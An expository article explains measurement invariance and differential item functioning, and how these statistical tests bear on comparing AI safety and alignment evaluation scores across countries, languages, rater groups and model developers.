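# Measurement invariance as a test of whether alignment evaluations mean the same across populations

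## What it takes to compare an alignment score across groups

A test, questionnaire or rating scale has measurement invariance when respondents with the same amount of the attribute it measures give the same pattern of answers, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists and survey researchers check for this before they compare groups. The check is also relevant to alignment evaluations, which turn human judgements or the responses of AI models into a score for how safe, helpful or acceptable a system is. Developers and researchers often compare these scores between countries and languages, or average them into one number.

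Suppose a company asks 500 people in each of two countries to rate the safety of the same 200 replies from its assistant, from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). The average is 4.1 in country A and 3.6 in country B, a gap too large to be due to chance. The company then has to work out what the gap means. This hypothetical case resembles a real study. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected safety judgements on 990 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The 173 raters lived in the United States and India, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings.

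The two publics may hold different values, so that people in country B object to replies that people in country A find acceptable. Individuals certainly disagree in this way. Sepúlveda Coelho (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 open-ended answers from people in 75 countries and found that some want guardrails on AI systems while others reject them. Such disagreement may not follow national borders.

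Raters in both countries may also see the replies in the same way but use the numbers differently. Survey methodologists call such a habit a response style. Some people avoid the ends of a scale, and some tend to agree whatever the question. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), a study from outside safety research, reports ratings from listeners in Japan, Argentina and Italy. The Japanese ratings were higher on average and closer to the middle of the scale, a pattern that can produce a gap between countries even if all the listeners perceived the music the same way.

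Or the question itself may mean different things to different raters. A translator has to find a word for "safe", and even within one language raters disagree about what the word covers. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate human answers, reuses the DICES ratings and reproduces a conversation in which the chatbot tells a user that they need not talk to it if they don't want to. The rater must say whether this is unsafe "for any reason", and the question names violence, bias and misinformation among the possible reasons. A rater who keeps to that list will probably answer no. Another, who takes "unsafe" to include coldness towards someone who may be upset, could answer yes, even if both find the reply equally cold. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat this as a general difficulty in evaluating generative AI, because the concepts are abstract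 and people across cultures and languages may disagree about what they mean.

The average cannot show which of these explanations is correct. If the groups hold different values, the company has to decide whose standard to apply. If they use the scale differently, the scores need correcting, and if they read the question differently, the question needs improving. Equal averages would not rule out a difference between groups either. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2022) points out that a fault in the instrument can hide a true difference as well as create a false one.

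### Training, benchmarks and pluralistic alignment

Ratings of this kind shape the models themselves, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three basic steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between candidate replies and use them to train a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer. Finally, the language model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards replies that score well. These steps are now part of a longer process called post-training. A single reward model often learns from all the raters at once, so its target blends their judgements, whatever their reasons for disagreeing.

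Developers and outside auditors test models with safety benchmarks. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) divides a benchmark into a set of prompts, many of them requests for harmful help, and a scoring protocol, which consists of a judge (usually another language model), a rubric defining what counts as unsafe, and a scale. The result is most often a proportion, such as the unsafe-response rate, which is the share of prompts that the model answers unsafely. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 per cent rely on pass-or-fail rates of this sort. It also stresses that a safety benchmark is normative, because someone has to decide what counts as harm before measuring it.

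Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI systems serve people with different values instead of one averaged preference. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) explains the three forms using the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Under Overton pluralism, a model sets out the range of positions people hold. Under steerable pluralism, it argues faithfully from a perspective the user specifies, such as prioritizing people with limited mobility. Under distributional pluralism, its answers match the shares of each view in a population, so if half the residents want a broad expansion, half the model's answers should favor one.

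Anyone who claims success also has to state whose preferences define it, and a population average can be misleading. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, one favouring an option with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. A model that assigns each group the other's probability reproduces the overall figure of 0.5 exactly but is wrong about both groups. Detecting this error requires a score for each group, and those scores have to be comparable.

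### Latent variables and the definition of invariance

A construct is the attribute that an evaluation is meant to measure, such as perceived harm or a model's readiness to refuse dangerous requests. Nobody can observe a construct directly. Khan and Hadfield-Menell note that evaluators infer harmfulness from signs such as compliance with a malicious request or details that someone could act on. A statistical model represents the construct as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that is usually assumed to drive the answers. An item is one question, rating scale or prompt that yields one response, and the respondent is the person or AI model that gives it.

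Leitgöb and colleagues illustrate this with attitudes to immigration in Germany and the United States. On three items, respondents rate how much they agree that the country should welcome immigrants, support them on arrival and encourage them to come. The attitude is the latent variable, which shifts all three answers in the same direction. Each answer also has its own error.

With these terms the definition of measurement invariance fits on one line:

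f(response | latent value, group) = f(response | latent value)

Here f stands for a probability distribution and the vertical bar means "given". Once we know a respondent's latent value, knowing their group does not help us predict their answers any better. In *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*, Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues (2014) take this formulation from the psychometrician Gideon Mellenbergh and add that group membership may affect the responses, but only through the latent variable. Their example is a questionnaire on agreeableness. If it is invariant with respect to the wish to make a good impression, two equally agreeable people will get the same scores, apart from measurement error, however much each wants to look good. Otherwise, a high score may reflect either agreeableness or the wish to make a good impression.

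A little arithmetic connects the definition to the two-country case. For a yes-or-no item, the share of "unsafe" answers in a group is

P(unsafe | group) = Σ P(unsafe | latent value, group) × P(latent value | group)

where the sum runs over the possible latent values. Suppose, to keep it simple, that raters see either serious harm or slight harm in a reply. In country A half of them see serious harm. Of these, 80 per cent answer "unsafe", against 20 per cent of those who see slight harm, and the overall share is 50 per cent. In country B the share is 62 per cent. One way to reach that figure is for 70 per cent of raters in B to see serious harm and to turn perceptions into answers just as raters in A do (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62). Invariance then holds, and the gap reflects a real difference in perceived harm.

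B could also reach 62 per cent if half of its raters saw serious harm, as in A, but B's raters used the label more readily. Suppose 90 per cent of those who see serious harm use it, as do 34 per cent of those who see slight harm (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.62). Invariance then fails, and the gap comes entirely from the instrument. A single item cannot distinguish the two cases, which is one reason tests of invariance use several.

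In the formula, a difference in values changes how the latent variable is distributed within a group, while a difference in scale use or in how raters read the question changes how a latent value turns into a response. But whether a difference in values belongs in the score depends on the construct. If the evaluation is meant to measure harm as raters perceive it, their values are part of what it measures. If it is meant to measure a fact about the reply, such as whether its instructions for making a poison would work, the same difference in values distorts the score.

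Scores can be comparable across groups whether they are equal or very far apart, so Leitgöb and colleagues warn against confusing measurement invariance with equal scores. Statisticians distinguish weaker and stronger forms of invariance (configural, metric and scalar), which allow different comparisons.

### Three designs

Alignment research compares groups in three main ways, and the definition applies a little differently to each.

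**People rate AI outputs.** The respondents are the raters, the groups are their countries or demographic categories, and the latent variable is perceived harm, or perceived helpfulness in preference data. DICES has this design, as do the other datasets that *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) brings together. In these datasets, people judge, for example, the safety of generated images or the offensiveness of short texts. D3, a collection of offensiveness ratings, suits a comparison better than PRISM because its raters from different countries judge the same texts. In PRISM, each participant rates their own conversation with a chatbot, so no two people respond to the same item, and a difference between countries may come from what people chose to talk about. Other studies ask people to choose between outputs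 instead of rating them. In the survey behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 15,000 people from representative samples in five countries picked the reply they preferred from a set that varied along a known dimension of cultural values.

**AI models answer the same benchmark in several languages.** The models are the respondents and the languages are the groups. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations (models with particular text-generation settings) on MultiJail, a benchmark of 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages. A judge model graded the replies, which the researchers then sorted into safe and unsafe. The latent variable is the model's safety robustness. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used the same design with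 mathematics and general-knowledge questions, where the latent variable is ability.

When the same model answers in every language, "group" refers to a version of the test rather than a population. This is rare in human testing, where a person normally belongs to one country. The model may also really be less safe in one language than in another, so a poor score in Swahili could come from a weakness in the model, from a prompt that changed its meaning in translation, or from a judge that grades Swahili badly.

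**AI models answer a survey written for people, and researchers score them against national survey results.** OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA use this method, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists both as widely used survey benchmarks. GlobalOpinionQA provides the distribution of opinions in each country. *PLURAL* (2026) measures a model's distance from the cultural profile of a target country, using the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 92 countries. The latent variable in these evaluations is a value or attitude. *GYROval* (2026), for example, uses an index of emancipative values, roughly people's support for personal freedom and equality.

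This design compares a model's survey answers with people's, so it needs invariance twice. The items have to work alike across every country whose answers serve as a standard, and also across people and models. The second requirement is more troublesome. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare giving a model such a survey to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may return a number even though the robot has no pulse. A language model's survey answers alone cannot show whether it has anything that corresponds to a human value.

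### Where invariance testing comes from

The statistics of measurement invariance grew out of factor analysis, a method for finding a few latent variables behind many correlated answers. Researchers noticed early on that the pattern they found could depend on which people they had selected. In 1971 Karl Jöreskog extended the method so that an analyst could fit one model to several groups together and test whether its parameters were the same in each. The now standard levels of invariance derive from work William Meredith published in 1993.

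Researchers in educational testing came to much the same problem through a concern with fairness. They wanted to know whether an exam question puts some pupils at a disadvantage compared with equally able pupils from another group. They used item response theory, which predicts each answer from the respondent's latent value and the properties of the item, and they studied item bias, now usually called differential item functioning.

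Large cross-national programmes such as the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey then made comparison between countries routine. But according to Leitgöb and colleagues, only a very small share of comparative studies in the social sciences test for invariance before comparing. Some researchers think the requirement is too strict, including the political scientist Christian Welzel, who created the index that *GYROval* uses. The tests are newer in AI evaluation. In November 2026, Dhar and colleagues described their study as, to their knowledge, the first systematic study of whether item response theory carries over when a benchmark is translated.

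## The configural, metric and scalar tests

Tests of measurement invariance usually start from a model of how a single answer comes about. Suppose people in groups A and B use an assistant for a week and then rate it from 1 to 7 on four items: how useful, clear, thorough and trustworthy they found it. The construct is perceived helpfulness. The factor model describes each answer as

response = ν + λ × latent value + error

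The intercept ν (nu) is the expected answer from someone whose latent value is zero. The loading λ (lambda) is how many points the expected answer rises when the latent value rises by one unit, so an item with a loading near zero is almost unrelated to the construct. The error is everything else that affected the answer, such as a bad mood or a quirk of the wording. Each item has its own intercept and loading, but all four of a person's answers depend on the same latent value.

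Nobody can see the latent values, so the analyst works from what the model implies about whole groups. If the errors average out to zero, an item's mean in a group is

mean = ν + λ × latent mean

and if the errors on different items are unrelated, two items vary together only through the latent variable:

covariance = λ of one item × λ of the other × latent variance

Software then searches for the loadings, intercepts and error variances that bring the model's implied means, variances and covariances closest to those in the data. In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst decides beforehand which items belong to which latent variable. In Jöreskog's multiple-group version, the analyst can also require any parameter to have the same value in A and B. To test invariance, the analyst imposes these equalities one set at a time and checks how much worse the model fits.

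### Adding the constraints

A model that does not fit one group cannot hold in both, so it makes sense to fit each group separately first. Cieciuch and Davidov (2012), in *A comparison of the invariance properties of the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21*, did this with a questionnaire in which students in Germany and Poland read short portraits of people and rated how much each person resembled them. Each portrait represents a value, such as benevolence. In Poland, the portrait about forgiving others was only weakly related to benevolence (standardized loading 0.27, where 1 means a perfect correlation), and the researchers dropped it.

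The analyst also has to fix a scale, because a latent variable has no natural unit or zero point. Doubling every latent value and halving every loading would leave all the predictions unchanged. The analyst can set the latent mean to 0 and the latent variance to 1, or give one item, the marker, a loading of 1 so that the latent variable takes that item's unit. A marker works only if it behaves the same way in both groups, since any difference in it will appear as a spurious difference in the other items. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) use a marker in their tutorial in *Does strict invariance matter* and advise choosing another item if the first fails a later test.

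**Configural invariance.** The first joint model assumes that the same items reflect the same latent variables in both groups, but lets the intercepts, loadings and error variances differ. In the assistant example, the model has 14 figures to fit in each group: four means, four variances and six covariances. It uses 12 parameters per group, four of each kind, which leaves two degrees of freedom per group. The model can fail to fit only in these four respects across the two groups. If it fits badly, perhaps because people in B see trustworthiness as separate from usefulness, then no single helpfulness score describes both groups. If it fits well, the groups share a structure, but this doesn't yet justify comparing any quantities between them.

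**Metric invariance.** The analyst next makes each item's loading equal across groups. A unit of the latent variable now means the same in A and B, so the model can estimate B's latent variance, which was previously fixed at 1. Four equality constraints minus one freed parameter add three degrees of freedom, for a total of seven. If the model still fits well, the analyst can compare associations, such as whether perceived helpfulness rises with experience of chatbots at the same rate in both groups. Leitgöb and colleagues specify that this applies to unstandardized associations, such as covariances and regression slopes. Cieciuch and Davidov also take equal loadings as a sign that people in both groups interpret the items in the same way. That is generous, because two groups can read a word differently even if their answers track the construct equally closely.

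The test of **scalar invariance** also makes the intercepts equal across groups, which raises the degrees of freedom to ten. The groups now share a zero point, so the model can estimate how far B's latent mean lies from A's. If the model still fits, the latent means are comparable. If the answers are continuous, plain averages of the ratings are comparable too.

**Strict invariance.** Some analysts also equate the error variances, which gives the example 14 degrees of freedom. Only strict invariance fully satisfies the one-line definition of invariance, because the spread of the answers is part of their distribution. Most applied studies skip this test, according to Leitgöb and colleagues, because comparing latent means does not require it.

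### What unequal intercepts and loadings do to an average

Suppose Group A's loadings are 1 for "useful", 0.8 for "clear", 0.9 for "thorough" and 1 for "trustworthy", and every intercept is 4. Group B has the same values except that its intercept for "trustworthy" is 3, perhaps because the translator chose a word that people reserve for close friends. If the two groups find the assistant equally helpful, with a latent mean of 0 in each, Group A averages 4 on every item, while Group B averages 4 on three items and 3 on "trustworthy". The overall scores are 4.00 and 3.75, and the difference is due entirely to Group B's lower intercept.

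The same fault can also hide a real difference between the groups. The four loadings average 0.925, so if B's latent mean is 0.27 higher than A's, B's score rises by 0.27 × 0.925, or about 0.25. Both groups then score 4.00, although people in B find the assistant more helpful.

The scalar test can detect the fault because it holds the intercepts equal, so only a difference in B's latent mean can account for the gaps between the groups, and that difference shifts every item in proportion to its loading. In the case with equal latent means, the gaps are 0, 0, 0 and −1. Simple least squares puts B's latent mean at −0.29. This predicts gaps of between 0.23 and 0.29 on the three sound items, which have none, and accounts for less than a third of the gap on "trustworthy". The model fits badly, so scalar invariance is rejected.

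The scalar test cannot detect a bias that shifts every item in proportion to its loading. Suppose B's raters are harsher about everything, so that their intercepts are lower by 0.5, 0.4, 0.45 and 0.5, which is half of each item's loading. The item means are then exactly those of a group whose latent mean is half a unit lower, so the model fits perfectly and the scalar test passes. Cieciuch and Davidov write that under scalar invariance bias in scale use does not affect the differences between groups, but the test can establish this only for bias that affects some items more than others, relative to their loadings.

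Unequal loadings distort comparisons of change between groups. With all the intercepts back at 4, B's loading for "thorough" might be 0.3 instead of 0.9 because the translated word mostly suggests length. If a new model then raises perceived helpfulness by one unit in both groups, A's average rises by 0.925 and B's by only 0.775, so the improvement seems about 16 per cent smaller for B. If only the intercepts had differed, both averages would have risen by 0.925. Comparing improvements therefore requires equal loadings, and intercepts that stay constant within each group from one version to the next. Comparing how helpful the two groups find the assistant at any one time also requires equal intercepts between the groups.

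### Judging whether a step has failed

Real data never match a model exactly, and adding constraints almost always makes the match worse. The oldest measure of the mismatch is the chi-square statistic, which grows with the distance between the implied and observed figures and with the number of respondents. If the model is correct, chi-square equals the degrees of freedom on average. Likewise, if the constraints added at a step are correct, the rise in chi-square equals the added degrees of freedom on average. The metric step in the assistant example adds three degrees of freedom, so if the loadings were really equal, chi-square would rise by more than 7.8 less than 5 per cent of the time.

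The result of a chi-square test depends on sample size. A discrepancy too small to matter may add 3 points to chi-square with 500 respondents and about 30 with 5,000, so with a large enough sample the test will reject almost any equality. In *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, Meade, Johnson and Braddy (2008) simulated data that violated invariance. They found that other fit indices were much less sensitive to sample size than chi-square tests and more sensitive to the violations.

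The two most common alternatives both start from the amount by which chi-square exceeds the degrees of freedom. The comparative fit index (CFI) sets this excess against that of a baseline model in which the items are unrelated:

CFI = 1 − (excess of the model / excess of the baseline)

A CFI of 1 is the best possible. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, so lower is better. It is the square root of the excess (chi-square minus the degrees of freedom) divided by both the degrees of freedom and the number of respondents. Many researchers accept values up to 0.08.

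The usual limits for a step go back to Chen's (2007) simulations in *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance*. As Cieciuch and Davidov apply them to samples above 300, a step fails if CFI falls by more than .01, with a rise in RMSEA of more than .015 as supporting evidence. If the baseline's excess is 2,000 and the model's is 40, CFI is .98, and constraints that add another 20 points of excess lower it to .97. The CFI limit therefore allows the model's excess to grow by up to one per cent of the baseline's. The baseline's excess depends on how strongly the items correlate, so for a questionnaire with loosely related items and a baseline excess of 500, the same limit allows only 5 points.

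So a change of .01 has no fixed meaning, and methodologists dispute its use as a limit. Meade and colleagues suggest a stricter limit of .002. *Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences* reviews evidence that no single limit performs well across models and datasets, and proposes simulating one for each study. Chen's own simulations had already shown that the indices change more when the groups are equal in size. They also showed that when the bias runs in the same direction on every faulty item, the change in fit does not grow steadily with the number of faulty items. The example of the harsher raters suggests that this happens because a shift shared by most of the items starts to look like a difference in the latent mean.

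The choice of fit measure may well affect what gets published. *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting* (Putnick and Bornstein, 2016) reviewed invariance tests in psychology and found that studies reporting alternative fit indices also reported higher levels of invariance. These indices may be more lenient, or researchers may report whichever index their scale passes.

### A scale that passed

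Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, developed a 13-item questionnaire on how critically people treat what AI tools tell them. Five items concern checking the output, four concern the motivation to learn how the models work, and four concern reflection on the wider consequences of relying on AI. Each group of items has its own latent variable, and a general one stands above all three. The researchers tested whether the questionnaire works alike for men and women, with 376 participants in total:

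| Step | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 225.99 | 124 | .973 | .056 |
| Metric | 236.39 | 136 | .975 | .052 |
| Scalar | 248.61 | 145 | .974 | .051 |
| Strict | 275.27 | 158 | .973 | .050 |

Equating the loadings raised chi-square by 10.40 for 12 degrees of freedom, which is less than the average rise expected from chance alone. Equating the intercepts raised it by 12.22 for 9 degrees of freedom, below the 16.9 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. These differences are a rough guide, because the estimation method adjusts chi-square for non-normal answers, and the difference between two adjusted values needs its own correction. With that correction, Lau and colleagues found no significant loss of fit at any step. CFI never fell by more than .001, so the questionnaire would pass even under the stricter limit of .002. RMSEA improved,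 which can happen because it measures misfit per degree of freedom and each step adds degrees of freedom.

On this evidence, researchers can compare the latent means of men and women, but with 376 people split between the two groups, the tests could easily miss small differences in loadings or intercepts. At the scalar and strict steps, the software also warned of a nearly singular matrix, which can mean that the data do not determine every parameter. Lau and colleagues investigated this and found only a minor problem. Invariance between men and women also does not establish invariance between countries.

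*Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (Hossain and Nawmi, 2026) reports that a 20-item scale also passed, reaching scalar invariance across gender, first-generation status and field of study among 382 undergraduates at one American university. In both questionnaires, people report their own habits rather than judge a model's replies, as most alignment evaluations need them to do.

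### Partial invariance

Surveys rarely reach full scalar invariance, but only one or two items may be responsible. The analyst can then let those items differ between the groups and keep the others equal, which gives partial invariance. In the assistant example, letting B's intercept for "trustworthy" differ leaves three items on which the groups agree, and the model correctly estimates that their latent means are the same. The raw averages are still 4.00 and 3.75, so the correction helps only if the analyst compares latent means.

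Tse and colleagues demonstrate the tests on real answers from 210 students to seven items on whether crying helps, comparing men with women. The metric step passed. At the scalar step chi-square rose significantly (43.41 on 20 degrees of freedom, p = .002), although CFI stayed at 0.99, high enough to accept the model. Modification indices, which estimate how much chi-square would drop if the analyst released a given constraint, pointed to the boundary between the two lowest answers on one item. After releasing that boundary and the item's error variance, Tse and colleagues estimated a gap of 0.64 units between the latent means, with a confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.99. They used judgement in accepting the repaired models, since the remaining losses of fit had p-values of .030 and .015, which would count as failures at the 5 per cent level.

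A common rule, which goes back to work by Barbara Byrne and others in 1989, is that a comparison needs two invariant items per latent variable. Leitgöb and colleagues report that some later studies found two items insufficient, while more recent simulations found that partial invariance works well under a range of conditions.

An analyst cannot tell from the data alone which items are sound. In the assistant example, B's item means were 4, 4, 4 and 3, and two explanations fit them perfectly. In the first, B's latent mean is 0 and its intercept for "trustworthy" is one point too low. In the second, B's latent mean is −1, "trustworthy" works the same in both groups, and B's intercepts for the other three items are 5, 4.8 and 4.9. People in B find the assistant as helpful as people in A do under the first explanation, but much less helpful under the second. Most analysts would prefer the first,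 which has one faulty item rather than three, but they would be assuming that faults are rare. An anchor item is one that the analyst assumes to be sound and uses to put the groups on one scale. Tests of single items for differential item functioning depend on the same kind of assumption. Tse and colleagues caution that searching for faults one at a time may not lead to the true model when many items are faulty.

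Measuring a construct with only a few items is risky. With three items, each group supplies exactly as many variances and covariances as the model has loadings and error variances, so the configural model always fits and its fit is uninformative. Testing the structure of a single latent variable within each group takes at least four items, and even then the analyst will have trouble if two items support one conclusion and two support the opposite. No one can run these tests on a survey that asks only for a single overall rating of an assistant.

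Cieciuch and Davidov provide some direct evidence on questionnaire length. In each country, 602 students answered the full 40-item values questionnaire, which has three to six portraits for each of ten values. Nine of the ten values reached at least partial scalar invariance. When they repeated the analysis on 21 of the same items, about two per value, chosen to match the short version in the European Social Survey, only seven values did. Since the people and their answers were the same, the loss must come from the missing items. It is not quite clear how much better the long version measures, because under the two-item rule a value with six portraits has more chances to produce a matching pair, and a matching pair is not necessarily sound.

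### Ratings in ordered categories

The factor model treats an answer as a continuous number, but a seven-point scale allows only whole numbers, and a safety label may allow only "safe" or "unsafe". For such items, statisticians apply the factor equation to an unobserved continuous reaction and add thresholds that divide it into categories. A seven-point item has six thresholds, and a safe-or-unsafe label has one. A rater who finds a reply slightly harmful still answers "safe" if their reaction is below the threshold.

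Because the unobserved reaction has no scale of its own, the analyst generally sets its intercept to zero and tests the thresholds instead, as *Scale length does matter* explains. The scalar step tests whether each category begins at the same point in both groups. People who avoid the ends of a scale, for example, have outer thresholds that lie further out. With yes-or-no items, the analyst cannot test the loadings separately from the thresholds, and usually equates both across groups in one step.

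Treating ordered response categories as continuous numbers can change the result of an invariance test. *Problematic smartphone use is more strongly associated with academic procrastination* compares students at two educational stages. When the researchers treated the answers as continuous, the metric step passed and CFI changed by only .001. When they used a method suited to ordered categories, equal thresholds and equal loadings both failed, and they decided not to compare latent means. The thresholds differed by only 0.14 on average, so the failure of equal thresholds was clearer statistically than practically. The usual limits for changes in CFI and RMSEA, .01 and .015, are also less dependable with ordered categories. *Fit Index Criteria for Multisample SEM with Ordinal Data*, a simulation study of three-, five- and seven-point items, found that both limits needed to be stricter.

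Tse and colleagues identified a further difference, which affects comparisons of averages or percentages. Scalar invariance is enough to compare raw averages when answers are continuous, but not when they are ordered categories, because the error variance then influences how many answers cross a threshold. For example, every rater in A and B might find a reply equally harmful, with a latent value of 0, and the threshold for "unsafe" might be 1 in both groups. If the reactions in A scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, 16 per cent of its raters answer "unsafe". If the standard deviation in B is 1.5, perhaps because people are rating in a second language, 25 per cent answer "unsafe". The raters in B are no more worried about the reply and apply the same standard, but they are less consistent. If the threshold were at 0, half of each group would answer "unsafe" regardless of the scatter,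 so the distortion is worst for labels that raters use rarely or nearly always.

To see how often this misleads, Tse and colleagues simulated ten-item questionnaires in which two groups had the same latent mean, loadings and thresholds, but three items had an error variance 2.25 times as large in one group. A standard test on the average scores should have found a difference in 5 per cent of simulations, but with seven-point items it found one in up to 19.52 per cent. The rates for five-point and yes-or-no items were nearly as high. The chance of detecting a real latent difference of 0.2 also fell, from about 81 to 34 per cent. Larger samples made false positives more frequent, because the spurious gap stayed the same size while the test became more sensitive. With 2,000 people per group, the false positive rate could exceed 50 per cent.

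Comparing latent means avoids the problem for items with three or more categories, where scalar or partial scalar invariance is enough. With yes-or-no items, a different threshold or a different amount of scatter can change the share of "unsafe" answers, and the analyst cannot separate the two effects without also equating the error variances. When Tse and colleagues skipped that step in their simulations, the test on latent means found differences that did not exist up to 30 per cent of the time. An evaluator who compares the percentage of replies that each country's raters call unsafe is comparing raw averages of a yes-or-no item, which requires strict invariance. Tse and colleagues also reviewed 31 psychological studies from 2017 and 2018 that used multiple-group factor analysis on ordered categories, and found that only 13 had tested for strict invariance.

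## Testing single items: differential item functioning

Evaluators may calculate an unsafe-response rate from several hundred prompts, each a yes-or-no item. The factor model can handle such items with thresholds, but a test of its overall fit does not identify which prompts cause any misfit. Item response theory (IRT) describes each item with its own S-shaped curve, so analysts can compare groups one item at a time. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when respondents with the same latent value but from different groups have different chances of giving the same answer.

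### Difficulty and discrimination

Suppose the respondents are AI models and θ (theta) is a model's safety robustness. The one-parameter logistic model, also called the Rasch model, gives the probability of a safe answer as

P = σ(θ − b)

where b is the difficulty of the prompt and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A model whose θ equals b answers safely half the time. The two-parameter model adds the prompt's discrimination, a:

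P = σ(a(θ − b))

When a is high, the chance of a safe answer rises steeply around b, so the prompt separates models that differ slightly in robustness. When a is low, the answer depends little on robustness.

The quantity inside σ is in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds. If a prompt is one logit harder in group B than in group A, a model with a 50 per cent chance of answering safely in A has a 27 per cent chance in B, since σ(−1) = 0.27. The same shift lowers a 90 per cent chance to 77 per cent and a 99 per cent chance to 97 per cent, so it changes the pass rate most for prompts that models pass about half the time.

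Multiplying out the two-parameter formula gives aθ − ab, which has the form of the factor equation, with the discrimination a as the loading λ and −ab as the intercept ν. If only b differs between groups, the curve keeps its shape and moves sideways. This is uniform DIF, which corresponds to a failure of scalar invariance. A difference in the discrimination a is non-uniform DIF, a failure of metric invariance. Suppose b is 0 in both groups, but a is 1 in group A and 0.5 in group B. A robust model with θ = 2 answers safely 88 per cent of the time in A and 73 per cent in B. A weak model with θ = −2 does so 12 per cent of the time in A and 27 per cent in B. The prompt is harder in B for robust models and easier for weak ones, so an average over all the models may show no difference.

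The logistic models have no separate error variance, so erratic answers flatten the curve, which lowers the value of a. A single probability describes the whole distribution of answers to a yes-or-no item, so an item with the same a and b in both groups meets the full definition of invariance.

### Running the test

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested for DIF between developers on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They had answers from 81 models to 398 prompts and counted an answer as a pass only if two judge models both gave it the top score. If every prompt measures the same readiness to refuse, models with equal readiness should be equally likely to pass a given prompt, whoever developed them. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic.

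The analyst first matches respondents on the latent value, most simply by grouping them by total score. This works under the Rasch model, where the total score contains all the information about θ that the answers provide. Wallin and Huang (2026) explain in *Differential Item Functioning* that the total score leaves out some of this information under the two-parameter model. Groups with different average robustness can therefore seem to differ on a sound item. Stewart and colleagues instead estimated each model's refusal ability with an IRT model and sorted the models into three bands.

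Next comes the comparison within matched respondents. The Mantel–Haenszel method counts safe and unsafe answers in each band and pools the bands into one odds ratio:

odds ratio = Σ(safe in A × unsafe in B / n) ÷ Σ(unsafe in A × safe in B / n)

where n is the number of respondents in the band. Suppose that in the lower band 30 of 60 respondents in A answer safely, against 20 of 60 in B, and that in the upper band the figures are 48 and 40 of 60. The sums are 18 and 9, so the odds of a safe answer are twice as high in A. The method is easy to compute but can miss non-uniform DIF, and it breaks down when a band has too few answers of one kind. Zhang and colleagues got no value for about 32 per cent of their combinations of prompt and language.

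Logistic regression can test for DIF without grouping respondents into score bands. The analyst predicts the answer from the matching score, then adds the respondent's group, then the product of group and score. The item has uniform DIF if adding group improves the prediction, and non-uniform DIF if adding the product does, which means the group difference changes with the latent value.

Lord's chi-square compares the two groups' curves directly. The analyst estimates a and b in each group, puts the estimates on a common scale and combines the two differences, weighted by their uncertainty, into one statistic. For an item that works the same way in both groups, the statistic exceeds 6.0 5 per cent of the time. Each group must have enough respondents to estimate a curve, and Stewart and colleagues judged that 11 Anthropic models might not be enough.

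Testing 398 prompts at a 5 per cent error rate each would flag about 20 by chance. Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 sets of answers without any DIF, took the largest statistic from each set, and flagged a prompt only if its statistic in the real data was higher than 95 per cent of these maxima. Dhar and colleagues used the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is designed to keep false alarms to 5 per cent of the items flagged.

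A significant shift may still be too small to matter, so the analyst should also report an effect size. *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees* (Henninger, Debelak and Strobl, 2022) describes the Educational Testing Service's scale, which multiplies the logarithm of the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio by 2.35 and reverses the sign. DIF is negligible if the absolute value of the result is at most 1 or the result does not differ significantly from 0. It is large if the absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly above 1. The odds ratio of 2 in the example gives an absolute value of 1.63, but with only 240 respondents this is not significantly above 1, so the item is classed between negligible and large. A difference of one logit in b gives 2.35, well above the 1.5 threshold for large DIF.

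Wyman and Zhang (2026) estimate from a rough literature search that about 1.6 per cent of differential item functioning (DIF) studies report effect sizes. Their paper, *Consensus Among Differential Item Functioning Effect Size Measures*, compares 15 measures in simulations and recommends reporting three, including the Mantel–Haenszel measure.

A large shift on one item can have little effect on the total score. On a benchmark of 200 prompts, one prompt that goes from 50 to 27 per cent safe changes the overall rate by about 0.1 percentage points. Twenty such prompts change it by 2.3 points if they all shift the same way, but shifts in opposite directions can cancel out.

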